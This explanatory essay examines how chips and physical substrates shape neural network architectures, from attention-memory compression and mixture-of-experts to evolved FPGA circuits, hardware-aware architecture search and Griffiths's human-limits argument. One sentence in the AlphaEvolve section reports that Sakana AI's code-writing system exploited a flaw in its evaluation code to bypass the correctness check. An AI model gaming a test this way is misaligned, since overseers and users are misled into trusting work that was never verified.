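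These networks differed somewhat from the recurrent networks of the 1990s. They borrowed their overall layout from the transformer and some components from Mamba2, a newer design with a purely linear recurrence, which had the best score, 8.62. Danieli and colleagues also had to simplify the recurrence to make their method practical, so each component of the state updates separately and only later layers mix them. Other nonlinear designs still run slowly. *ParaTTT* (2026) gives the example of M²RNN, a network from the same year that has a richer state and must process text in sequence.

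### Operations per byte

A transformer loses its advantage when it generates text, because each new token depends on the one before. The chip then spends most of its time loading weights, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units.

Take an n-by-n matrix of weights, each stored in 2 bytes, and multiply it by one token's vector. At two operations per weight, the chip does 2n² operations. It also has to load every weight, which means moving 2n² bytes:

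2n² operations ÷ 2n² bytes = 1 operation per byte.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. So it can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When it generates text for a single user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Processing many users' text together, which is called batching, raises the ratio, and How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works out by how much. With B tokens at once, the chip does 2Bn² operations. It still loads the weights only once, and it moves another 4Bn bytes for the vectors going in and out:

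2Bn² ÷ (2n² + 4Bn) = Bn ÷ (n + 2B)

When B is much smaller than n, this is approximately B. An H100 therefore needs about 300 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy, or about 320 by the exact formula if n is 8,000. Training easily exceeds this threshold, as does processing a long prompt, because one text can supply thousands of tokens.

Batching doesn't change any user's answer, apart from small rounding differences, so it can't affect the model's strategy. It also doesn't help with attention. For every token, each attention layer produces a key, which later tokens match against, and a value, the information they take from it. The program stores both to avoid recomputing them. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, users share the model's weights, but each needs a separate store of keys and values. Adding users therefore increases attention's arithmetic and the data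 it has to load in proportion, and the ratio of arithmetic to data stays low however large the batch.

### Shrinking the attention memory

This store, the attention memory, grows with the length of the text, and designers have worked hard to shrink it. The table shows their progress. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the 2024 figures. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) provides the 2026 figure, which leaves out a small fixed-size memory for recent tokens. The last column divides the total by the H100's memory bandwidth.

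| Model | Attention memory per token | For 100,000 tokens | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 516 kilobytes | 52 gigabytes | 15 milliseconds |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 328 kilobytes | 33 gigabytes | 10 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 70 kilobytes | 7 gigabytes | 2 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.9 kilobytes | 0.09 gigabytes | 0.03 milliseconds |

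The gentler methods restrict the model's strategy only mildly, because they keep an entry for every token and so leave all of the text reachable. An attention layer has many heads, each of which does its own matching, and in Llama and Qwen several heads share one set of keys and values. Those heads can still match on different things, but they all work from the same description of each token. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores one short vector per token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it. Any information that later tokens draw from an earlier one has to fit into that vector.

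Sparse attention further restricts what a model can read. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merge several neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers then read only the entries that a small scoring network, called an indexer, selects as most relevant. Other layers read everything, but in a much more compressed form. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that read a memory compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens of text, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries. Recent tokens also stay available individually.

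A model with full attention can find a distant telephone number by attending to each digit. V4-Flash can find it only if the merging preserves the digits and the indexer picks the right entry. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that the history the model attends to is no longer the same as the list of tokens. Training may therefore favor representations that work as summaries, although this is a prediction from the design, not a finding about the trained model.

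V4.1-Flash also changes how information flows between layers. In an ordinary transformer, a token at layer 30 can attend to information computed at an earlier token by layer 29. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the upper 20 attend to distant tokens only through a memory built from the output of layer 20. Information about a distant passage that took 25 layers to compute is therefore not directly available to later tokens. Some layers can make their own selection of entries, but others reuse an earlier layer's selection, so they can't use what that layer retrieved to select different entries.

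None of this obviously hurt performance. V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Flash overall while storing about a quarter as much attention memory. But V4.1-Flash is about twice the size and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the smaller memory.

Linear attention replaces the growing list with a matrix of fixed size. Each token updates the matrix, much as in a recurrent network, and the update is simple enough to compute in parallel during training. A million tokens therefore take no more memory than a thousand. The model gains a running summary that depends on the order of events, but it loses reliable access to individual tokens because old and new information share the same limited space. Most developers who use linear attention therefore mix it with layers that can still look up individual tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight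 model, has 69 linear layers and 24 sparse ones (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*), and GLM-5.3-Flash is also a hybrid.

Designers care a lot about efficiency on the chip, but they will give up some of it when quality suffers. The Chinese developer MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its early 2025 models, but later went back to ordinary attention after its engineers found that hybrid models did worse on questions requiring several linked lookups. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight models, including MiniMax's M2.5, which kept ordinary attention with shared keys and values.

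### Experts, coarse numbers and parallel writing

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

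The design makes batching harder. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives, on average, one token in 32. An operator needs about 9,600 tokens in progress to give every expert 300 at once. That suits companies with many users and chips, and NVIDIA accordingly advises developers to spread the experts over many GPUs.

Each token therefore uses only a few percent of the model's stored weights, though the total store is much larger. Usually a router picks the experts based on the token's current vector, which reflects its context. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, however, a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity alone, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money. V4.1-Flash adds 196 billion parameters in lookup tables and uses a small part of them for each token. Both choices might lead a model to rely more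 on recall than on computation, but the hardware savings alone don't establish that they do.

DeepSeek limited how its V3 model routes tokens because data moved slowly between machines. It trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with export rules. On these chips, data still moved about four times as fast between GPUs in the same machine as between machines. DeepSeek therefore split the model's 256 experts among eight machines and allowed each token, which uses eight experts, to visit at most four machines. This rules out more than three-quarters of the possible sets of eight experts. V4 has no such limit, because DeepSeek reorganised how it divides the work among chips. The slow links are enough to explain why the engineers imposed the limit on V3. If it also affected how V3's experts specialised, then a restriction on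 interconnect speed helped to shape what the model learned.

Lower-precision numbers reduce the bytes in the ratio. Weights stored in 8 bits take half as long to load as 16-bit weights, and 4-bit weights take a quarter as long. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, and V4 stores its experts' weights in 4 bits. At lower precision, a model can no longer rely on very fine differences between numbers, but in trials on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. A network could in principle keep its accuracy while switching to a method that tolerates rounding better, and comparing scores wouldn't detect the change.

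The remaining way to raise the ratio is to generate several tokens each time the weights are read. DeepSeek-V3 does this with a small extra module that drafts the token after next, which the full model then checks. The draft is right 80% to 90% of the time, and generation runs 1.8 times as fast. Because the full model checks each draft, drafting doesn't change the information available to it when it runs. But V3 learned to predict the extra token alongside its main task, which could affect its internal representations, whereas DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash's drafting module only after the main network had finished pretraining.

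A text diffusion model departs further from ordinary generation by starting with a stretch of blank positions and filling them in over several passes, many at a time. If it works on 32 positions together, it uses each weight it loads in the calculations for 32 tokens, even when serving a single user. Google demonstrated an experimental model of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025.

A diffusion language model can use text on both sides of a gap, so it can write the end of a sentence before the middle. But tokens written in the same pass can't depend on each other. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit a pair of blanks, filling both at once may produce "New Angeles", which later passes must repair if the design allows it. The number of passes also determines how much step-by-step reasoning the model can do. There is some evidence that using text on both sides matters. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter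 diffusion model from 2025 whose training included filling in text from either direction, beat GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, though GPT-4o was much better at supplying the line after.

### From architecture to algorithm

There is good evidence that hardware affects which architectures people train, partly because designers state their reasons. DeepSeek's engineers recorded a small example of the hardware lottery. They devised an 8-bit logarithmic number format that gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. They didn't use it because converting to and from it on a GPU could add 50% to 100% to the time spent on communication. This is close to the comparison that Hooker thought was hard to make, since they rejected the format for its speed even though it gave better accuracy.

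Chips can also hold back whole architectures. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. Graph neural networks pass messages only along chosen links, whereas transformers link every token to every other. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this difference makes graph neural networks orders of magnitude slower to train than transformers on current hardware. Chip makers also advise developers directly. NVIDIA recommends wide networks with fewer layers over narrow ones with more, as long as accuracy holds up, which in effect favours fewer successive steps. Some developers automate such choices by timing candidate designs on a chip.

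Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers writing for SIGARCH, a computer architecture society, describe a loop in which hardware favours certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies build chips even more specialised for them. Different hardware might start a different loop. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) points out that softmax, which turns attention's match scores into weights, is hard to build efficiently into a circuit, and that designers are already replacing it with simpler functions.

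Transformers may dominate simply because they are better. The same review attributes their dominance to how well attention captures connections between distant parts of a text. A classical recurrent network has to compress all earlier text into one state, while a transformer can go back to any earlier token. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also describe the view that deep learning won fairly, because it improved with more computation. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) is sympathetic to Hooker's argument but agrees that the lottery doesn't prove the losing architectures were superior.

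But an architecture's quality is hard to separate from how well it fits the hardware. Developers usually compare architectures on the same budget, so the one that runs faster gets more training, and its higher score partly reflects the chip. The recurrent networks of Danieli and colleagues support this reading, since they did about as well as a transformer once they could train in parallel, though that result may not hold for models a hundred times larger. It seems most likely that transformers had a real advantage in looking things up and that GPUs greatly enlarged their lead.

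There is much less evidence on whether the winning architecture also learns different algorithms. Danieli and colleagues tested single-layer networks on a parity task, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A nonlinear recurrent network can solve this by keeping one bit and flipping it each time it reads a one. Both nonlinear recurrent networks in the experiment got every answer right. The transformer and the linear Mamba2, the two architectures that suit parallel chips best, scored 53% and 51%, barely better than guessing. A transformer with more layers, or one that writes out intermediate results, has other ways to attempt the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that large transformers fail at parity, but it does suggest that they would have to solve it by another method.

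On ordinary text, the comparison between the 7-billion-parameter models covers only their scores. The recurrent networks and the transformer predict the next token about equally well, but they might use similar algorithms or very different ones. Finding out would require tracing how each model handles the same passage, such as how it connects a pronoun to a name 500 tokens earlier. The transformer can attend to the name directly, while a recurrent network must keep some trace of it in its state across those 500 tokens.

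## Solutions found by testing on the physical device

In the cases so far, chips influenced architectures through people's decisions. Some automated searches involve the hardware more directly by running each candidate on a physical device, scoring its behavior and building new candidates from the best ones. If the same search finds different solutions on different hardware, the hardware is very likely the reason.

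### Circuits evolved on a chip

The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s and described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic gates a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells, each of which responds in a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the waves were about 100,000 times as long.

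The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones at two frequencies and recorded the average output voltage during each tone. The score was essentially the difference between the average outputs for the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the rest of that generation came from mixing and mutating strings that had scored well. No string in the first generation could do the task. After about 3,500 generations the output looked right, and by 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone.

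Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without harming performance. Only 32 cells affected performance, and several of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant badly harmed performance even though its output fed no other cell. The cell may have affected its neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but Thompson didn't establish which. The chip's designers meant its transistors to be fully on or fully off, but evolution could also use the states in between.

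The original paper describes a less fragile circuit than popular accounts do. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range it had experienced during evolution, and began to make errors in tests at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The paper reports no test on a second chip. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes the circuit as working only at the laboratory's temperature and exploiting manufacturing peculiarities of one chip.

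Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, ran that test with a different circuit on a modern FPGA. They evolved an oscillator to emit pulses at a target frequency, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. An oscillator the researchers designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of each other. The evolved oscillator was not very stable even on its own chip, where it drifted by up to 100 Hz, but its failure on two others shows how closely a solution can depend on the chip it evolved on.

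The tasks made this dependence likely. Thompson's circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only through the physical behaviour of its own parts. However, evolution doesn't always find something to exploit. *Evolution in Materio* describes a similar attempt to evolve a tone discriminator in liquid crystal, which succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Compiling a new circuit for a modern FPGA can take hours to days, which long made these experiments impractical. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) avoids the delay by rewriting small lookup tables on the chip, so a whole evolutionary run takes hours or days instead of years. Its networks have no clock and feed their outputs back into themselves, and gradient descent can't train them.

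### A nonlinearity made from rounding errors

Ordinary digital arithmetic also has quirks that a search can exploit. A neural network layer usually multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function. Without that function, extra layers add nothing, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product:

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

A deep linear network should be no more capable than a single layer, but OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) reports getting one to do more by exploiting how computers handle tiny numbers.

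The smallest positive normal number in the usual 32-bit format, m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces anything smaller in magnitude with zero. The sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m should be 1.9m. But if the computer first adds 2.5m and −1.6m, it gets 0.9m, replaces that with zero, and ends up with m. If it first adds −1.6m and m, it replaces −0.6m with zero and ends up with 2.5m. This makes arithmetic near zero nonlinear, so a supposedly linear layer can compute nonlinear functions there.

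Backpropagation can't find this trick, because it calculates slopes from the ideal formula, in which the layer is linear. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the weights, runs the network and shifts the weights toward the changes that scored best. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a linear network classified 92% of the test images correctly when trained by backpropagation and 96.7% when trained by evolution strategies. Its accuracy on the training images rose from 94% to over 99%.

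The comparison shows that a search using a computer's real outputs can find a solution that gradient descent on the ideal formula misses. The researchers had to deliberately scale the network's internal values down to around 10⁻³⁸, and there is no reason to run an ordinary network in that range.

OpenAI didn't report moving the trained network to other hardware, but the network's nonlinearity depends on a setting that varies between systems. Many processors can represent denormals, which are nonzero numbers closer to zero than the smallest normal floating-point number. TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, turned denormals off for its own operations, while Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library left them on. With denormals on everywhere, the gap between zero and the nearest representable number would shrink by a factor of about eight million, and the nonlinearity would stop working at the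 scale the network used.

### Architectures scored by measured speed

A search can also use a device simply as a stopwatch. *ProxylessNAS* (2018) describes a search for image-classifying networks that starts with several candidate operations at each position and learns how likely it should be to choose each one. It lowers a loss that includes the network's expected delay:

loss = prediction error + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ × expected delay

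Here w stands for the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The expected delay is the average of the candidates' predicted delays, weighted by their probabilities. For the phone, the predictions came from a model that closely matched real measurements.

The table gives the results for an Nvidia V100 GPU, an Intel server processor (CPU) and a Google Pixel 1 phone.

| Network designed for | Accuracy | Delay on GPU | Delay on CPU | Delay on phone |
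|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 75.1% | 5.1 ms | 204.9 ms | 124 ms |
| CPU | 75.3% | 7.4 ms | 138.7 ms | 116 ms |
| Phone | 74.6% | 7.2 ms | 164.1 ms | 78 ms |

For the GPU, the search produced a shallow, wide network with large operations, which use its many cores in parallel. For the CPU, it produced a deeper, narrower network with smaller operations. Each network keeps its accuracy on the other devices but loses its speed advantage. On the CPU, the GPU's network takes 48% longer than the one designed for the CPU. The GPU processed eight images at a time and the other devices processed one, so some of the difference may come from the workload.

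The delay penalty affected the design. Without it, the search found a network that took 158 milliseconds on the phone. Shrinking that network until it took 83 milliseconds left it with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for a network found with the penalty.

Small differences between devices seem to matter much less. *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports that networks designed for one mobile device did almost as well on three others as networks designed for those devices. On other kinds of hardware, some of the networks did very badly.

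Recent searches apply the method to language models. *LLMForge* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) searched for transformers suited to four chips, and the results were visibly different. For Nvidia's A100, which has plenty of memory bandwidth, the search produced the widest attention heads and kept the feed-forward layers about equally wide throughout. On Gemmini and Eyeriss, reading stored keys and values takes most of the effort of generating text, so the search made many heads share keys and values, as the designers of Llama and Qwen had done by hand, and compensated with wider feed-forward layers. For FLAT, it gave a small, shallow model with narrow heads.

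Jiang and colleagues took measurements on a physical chip only for the A100 and simulated the other three. To save time, they predicted how well most candidates would learn instead of training them. The predicted ranking correlated at 0.75 with the real one, so some of the smaller differences between the four designs may be errors.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that tested candidate architectures on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor, rejecting any that were too slow or used too much memory. An earlier project had judged efficiency by the size of the attention memory, but this did not reliably predict speed or memory use on real devices. At every model size, the new search selected short convolutions, which combine information from a token and the two before it, with a few attention layers between them. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten convolution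 layers and six attention layers. Even ten convolutions in a row can carry information only 20 tokens forward, so anything from further back has to pass through attention.

The model kept its speed advantage on the following year's phone, generating about 70 tokens a second compared with 55 for the similarly sized Llama 3.2 1B. But Liquid AI didn't report running the same search for a data-centre GPU, so it's hard to know how much of the design is due to the phone.

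These searches are good evidence that a device can determine a network's shape. Shape can affect strategy, since a shallow network can perform fewer successive steps, and a model with six attention layers can retrieve information from elsewhere in its input only a few times. But the studies compare the networks' accuracy and speed, not the algorithms they use. Two of the ProxylessNAS networks might classify a dog by the same features even though one is much deeper.

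### Matrix multiplication and AI-written chip code

In one case the hardware clearly changed an algorithm. The ordinary way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, while a method based on the mathematician Volker Strassen's work takes 49. AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system from 2022, searched for such methods by treating each one as a sequence of moves in a game, and found more than 14,000 that take 49 multiplications.

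DeepMind then ran the system with an extra reward for speed, which it measured by timing each finished algorithm on an Nvidia V100 or on Google's AI chip, the TPU v2. DeepMind reports that the resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10% to 20% faster than the methods commonly used on the same hardware. An algorithm found for one chip still gave correct answers on the other, but with less of a speed advantage. Some of the faster algorithms needed more additions than Strassen's, but the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, could combine their operations efficiently enough to make up for this. The result therefore depended on both the chip and its software.

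This changes how a network does one multiplication, but not the network's strategy. Any two exact methods give the same product apart from rounding, and the network uses that product in the same way.

AI systems now write much more of this low-level code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the versions that score best. It produced a 23% speedup in a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini. This kind of search can also produce programs that score well because of flaws in the test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported large speedups from a system that writes GPU code, then found that the system had sometimes used a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct answers.

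### Networks that learn in a material

In a physical neural network, the material does the calculation. For example, currents that meet at a junction add up, so a network of resistors can compute weighted sums, with the resistors' conductances as the weights.

Backpropagation is hard to run on such devices. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) explains that backpropagation has to send error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forward. It must also store each layer's values until the error signals arrive. A GPU can do both using its memory, but a device whose connections run in only one direction may not be able to do either.

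One way round this is to train a digital simulation and copy the weights to the device. *Beyond Silicon* warns of a "reality gap", in which the network learns to rely on details of the simulation that the device doesn't share. Engineers usually have to adjust the simulation to match each device they build. In 2022, as a compromise, Logan Wright, Peter McMahon and colleagues trained optical, mechanical and electronic systems by running the forward pass on the physical device, so that training included its real behaviour, and using a digital model only to calculate how to change the weights.

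Another option is reservoir computing, which leaves the material unchanged and trains only a simple readout of its responses. Researchers have even used ripples in a bucket of water. The method works with almost any material that responds in a complicated way. But training can't improve those responses, so matching the accuracy of a fully trained network may require a much larger system.

Some networks need no computer for learning at all. National Academies' *Frontiers of Materials That Learn* (2026) includes an account by the physicist Doug Durian of a network of adjustable resistors. Voltages at some junctions represent the input, and voltages at others give the answer. The researchers build two copies of the network. One settles freely, while they hold the outputs of the other at the correct voltages. A resistor network naturally settles into the state that uses the least power, so forcing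 its outputs to different values always uses more. Learning reduces the difference, C:

C = P(forced) − P(free)

The power in each resistor is its conductance k times the square of the voltage V across it. Gradient descent on C therefore changes each conductance as follows:

k ← k + α(V²free − V²forced)

Here α sets the step size. The circuitry for each resistor needs only that resistor's two voltages, so the network can learn without a central processor.

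After about 100 training steps, the network could distinguish three species of iris by their petal and sepal measurements with about 95% accuracy. Transistors allowed a later version to learn curves and curved boundaries between classes. On one task, it learned the average of the data first, then the slope and finally the curvature. Digital networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so this order isn't evidence of a strategy peculiar to the circuit. Durian said that the circuitry sometimes has difficulty using the transistors' nonlinearity.

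At the same workshop, the physicist Xiaoming Mao described training a network of springs on the same iris task, though so far Mao's group has changed the springs' stiffness only in simulation. The method also applies to electrical and acoustic systems, because their equations have the same linear structure. This is some evidence against a strong link between material and algorithm, since physically different networks could learn to do the same calculation.

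### Can an algorithm be separated from its material?

Laydevant and colleagues take the much stronger view that in brains and bodies "the hardware is the software", rather than something that runs separate software. One of their examples is the silicon retina, an early brain-inspired chip. Transistors can easily reproduce the eye's logarithmic response to light, and the resulting circuit also sharpened edges without anyone designing it to. By contrast, making electronics imitate an idealised neuron often takes complicated circuits and wastes energy.

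These examples show that some algorithms suit some materials better than others, but not that an algorithm can work in only one material. Laydevant and colleagues ask neuroscientists to look for principles of intelligence that work on any hardware, which would make little sense if their slogan were literally true.

A digital model can still be used after its computer breaks, because its weights work equally well on another machine. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considered deliberately giving up this separation of software from hardware. He suggested that analogue devices could use far less energy if each one learned to exploit its own physical quirks. The weights would then be useless on any other device, and what the device had learned would be lost when it broke. Hinton called this mortal computation, and the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved is a small example.

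A mortal device could pass on some of what it had learned through distillation, in which a new device is trained to reproduce the old one's outputs. This would preserve behaviour but not necessarily strategy, because the new device might produce the same outputs in a way that suited its own quirks.

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard questions the separation on other grounds. He argues that real information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material. A system that could think in principle might therefore need too much energy to exist in practice. This is a good argument against assuming that any material would work, but it concerns which systems people can build or evolution can produce. It doesn't show that two working systems can't share an algorithm.

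Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) challenges the idea that very different physical systems could have the same mental states. Cao argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of, and that neuroscience keeps finding more things that neurons do. A transistor could replace a neuron that only had to fire or stay silent, but far fewer materials would work if the replacement also had to respond to chemicals in the surrounding tissue. How much this matters for strategy depends on how detailed a description of the strategy we use. A brain and a chip could both add numbers by carrying digits even if no part of the chip did everything a neuron does.

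The strong view fits digital chips particularly badly, because engineers design them so that small physical differences don't change the result. The voltage on a wire can take any value, but a chip treats one range as 0 and another as 1, and each gate pushes its output into one of those ranges. A clock gives the voltages time to settle before the next step. This reliability takes extra energy, but it lets the same weights run on chips from different manufacturers with nearly identical results. Thompson removed the clock, and the evolved circuit came to depend on physical effects that ordinary digital design keeps out of the calculation.

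Rounding makes the results differ slightly. In low-precision arithmetic, adding a very small number to a large one may leave the large one unchanged, so a total can depend on the order of the additions, and different chips add in different orders. The effect is usually tiny, but when a language model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability, it can change which one ranks higher. The rest of the text may then diverge, even though the model has used the same weights and, very likely, the same method.

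Rounding could also affect which method a network learns, if low-precision training favours methods that tolerate rounding errors. But such a network would depend less on the exact behaviour of its chip than OpenAI's linear network, which depended on it completely.

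## Human limits and networks trained under them

A device's limits can also influence the strategies a system learns. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths argues that many familiar features of human intelligence are ways of coping with the limits of human life, and that machines without those limits may lack these features. Researchers have tested related ideas by imposing a limit on an artificial network and examining what it learns.

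### Three human limits

Cognitive scientists often try to understand an ability by asking what problem it solves and what an ideal solution would be. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) asks what all the problems people solve have in common and identifies three limits. People have little time, so they must learn from little data. Each person has one brain, with a fixed capacity for computation. People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another.

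People have to learn quickly because their time is limited. To survive, they must learn to recognise a tiger from far fewer than thousands of examples, and even a whole lifetime provides well under a million hours of experience. They manage because they start with good inductive biases, which are any factors other than the data that push a learner toward one conclusion. Machines have no fixed limit of this kind. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to someone talking without a break for more than 5,000 years. Developers can usually collect more data, and this has often worked better than trying to build in the right biases.

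Limited computation makes it useful to break problems into parts. With enough computation, a system could plan all the way to its final goal without subgoals. Go experts have said that some moves by recent AI systems seem alien, because they can't tell what the moves are for. Griffiths's explanation is that the system picks a move because it slightly raises the chance of winning many turns later, not because it completes a recognisable subgoal.

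The Rubik's cube is a second example. Twenty moves are enough to solve it from any position, but Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table, with little structure for a person to learn. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves but fit in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side first.

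Limits on human communication explain teaching, language and institutions such as scientific journals. People have to pass on their knowledge by talking, drawing and writing. If one copy of a machine is destroyed after sharing its data, the other copies still benefit from what it learned. Griffiths cites work suggesting that language builds sentences out of reusable parts because there is so little time to pass a language on.

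Griffiths cautiously concludes that AI systems without these limits might lack the traits that go with them. They would still be intelligent, but in a different way.

Go programs also have limited computation, which weakens the Go example. The game has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, couldn't plan to the end of the game. It looked some moves ahead and used neural networks to judge the resulting positions. Experts couldn't see subgoals in its play, but something inside its networks might still have worked as a subgoal.

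The Rubik's Cube supports Griffiths's reasoning in a way he doesn't mention. It has about 43 quintillion positions, far too many to list in a practical table of solutions, so programs that find short solutions also have to limit the memory and computation they use. Herbert Kociemba's well-known program first moves the cube into one of a smaller set of positions, then solves it from there. Reaching that set is a subgoal, although few people would recognise it by looking at the cube.

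A limit also doesn't determine how a system copes with it. Newborn gazelles, for example, have little time to learn to run, but they can run soon after birth. Griffiths notes that all animals share the three limits, so the limits alone can't explain why only people developed grammar and schools.

A system can also acquire the traits associated with a limit without facing that limit itself. Language models learn from text by people who did face such limits, and this text is full of explanations, plans and problems broken into steps. A model can pick up these habits by learning to predict the text. If a model lists subgoals before it answers, the habit might come from its own limited computation or from imitating people, whose computation is also limited.

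Rapid learning can come from training under an artificial limit. In a method called metalearning, a network practises on many tasks but gets only a little data on each. One popular version minimises

L(θ) = Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

Here θ is the network's starting weights, Lₜ is its error on task t, and α is the size of a learning step. The expression in the outer brackets gives the weights after one step of learning on that task, so training favours starting weights from which a single step leads to low error. Griffiths compares the search for good starting weights to evolution, and the single step to learning within a lifetime. The network runs on an ordinary chip, and its designer sets the one-step limit.

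### Balancing accuracy against effort

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the idea of limited computation a mathematical form. They assume that a mind tends to use the strategy with the best balance between the value of its results and the cost of computing them. In simplified notation, the best strategy h* is

h* = argmaxₕ ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)] )

E is the expected value, u is how good the result is, and argmax gives the strategy h that makes the difference largest, among those the brain can carry out. The cost is the value of what the person could have done instead with the time and mental effort the strategy takes.

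The speed of hardware can change which strategy is best, even when the slower and faster devices can run the same strategies. Suppose a careful method gets 95% of questions right and takes ten seconds per question, while a quick one gets 80% right and takes one second. If a correct answer earns one point and c points are deducted for each second, the careful method scores 0.95 − 10c per question on average and the quick one 0.80 − c. The quick method is better if c is more than 0.15 ÷ 9, or about 0.017. On a device that ran both methods a thousand times faster, the quick method would be better only if c were more than about 17.

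AI researchers had already developed a similar idea, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better, so the ideal program depends on the machine.

The approach can explain behaviour that looks irrational. Someone who wants to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles may take the second without looking at the rest, because all its payoffs are between $5.50 and $9.75. Accepting the first good-enough option is called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that it is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly. People don't have to work this out each time, since evolution and learning may already have given them good rules.

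The approach is more useful for generating hypotheses than for proving that people are efficient. If a prediction fails, a researcher can revise the assumed costs or the list of possible strategies, which makes the general idea hard to refute. In some perceptual tests, people gather more evidence before deciding than the ideal strategy requires. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how closely people follow the formula.

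### Limits on AI systems

AI systems have limits too. Every token a model writes takes chip time, a model can read only so much text at once, and some developers penalise long chains of thought. One can use the same reasoning to guess which human-like traits should reappear under these limits.

A penalty on long reasoning resembles the cost term in the formula. It should favour quick rules for easy questions, longer thought for hard ones, and stopping when an answer seems good enough. Limited room for text should favour summaries and notes. When several AI agents work on a task and each sees only part of the record, they need to explain things to one another, though agents with the same weights already share most of their knowledge.

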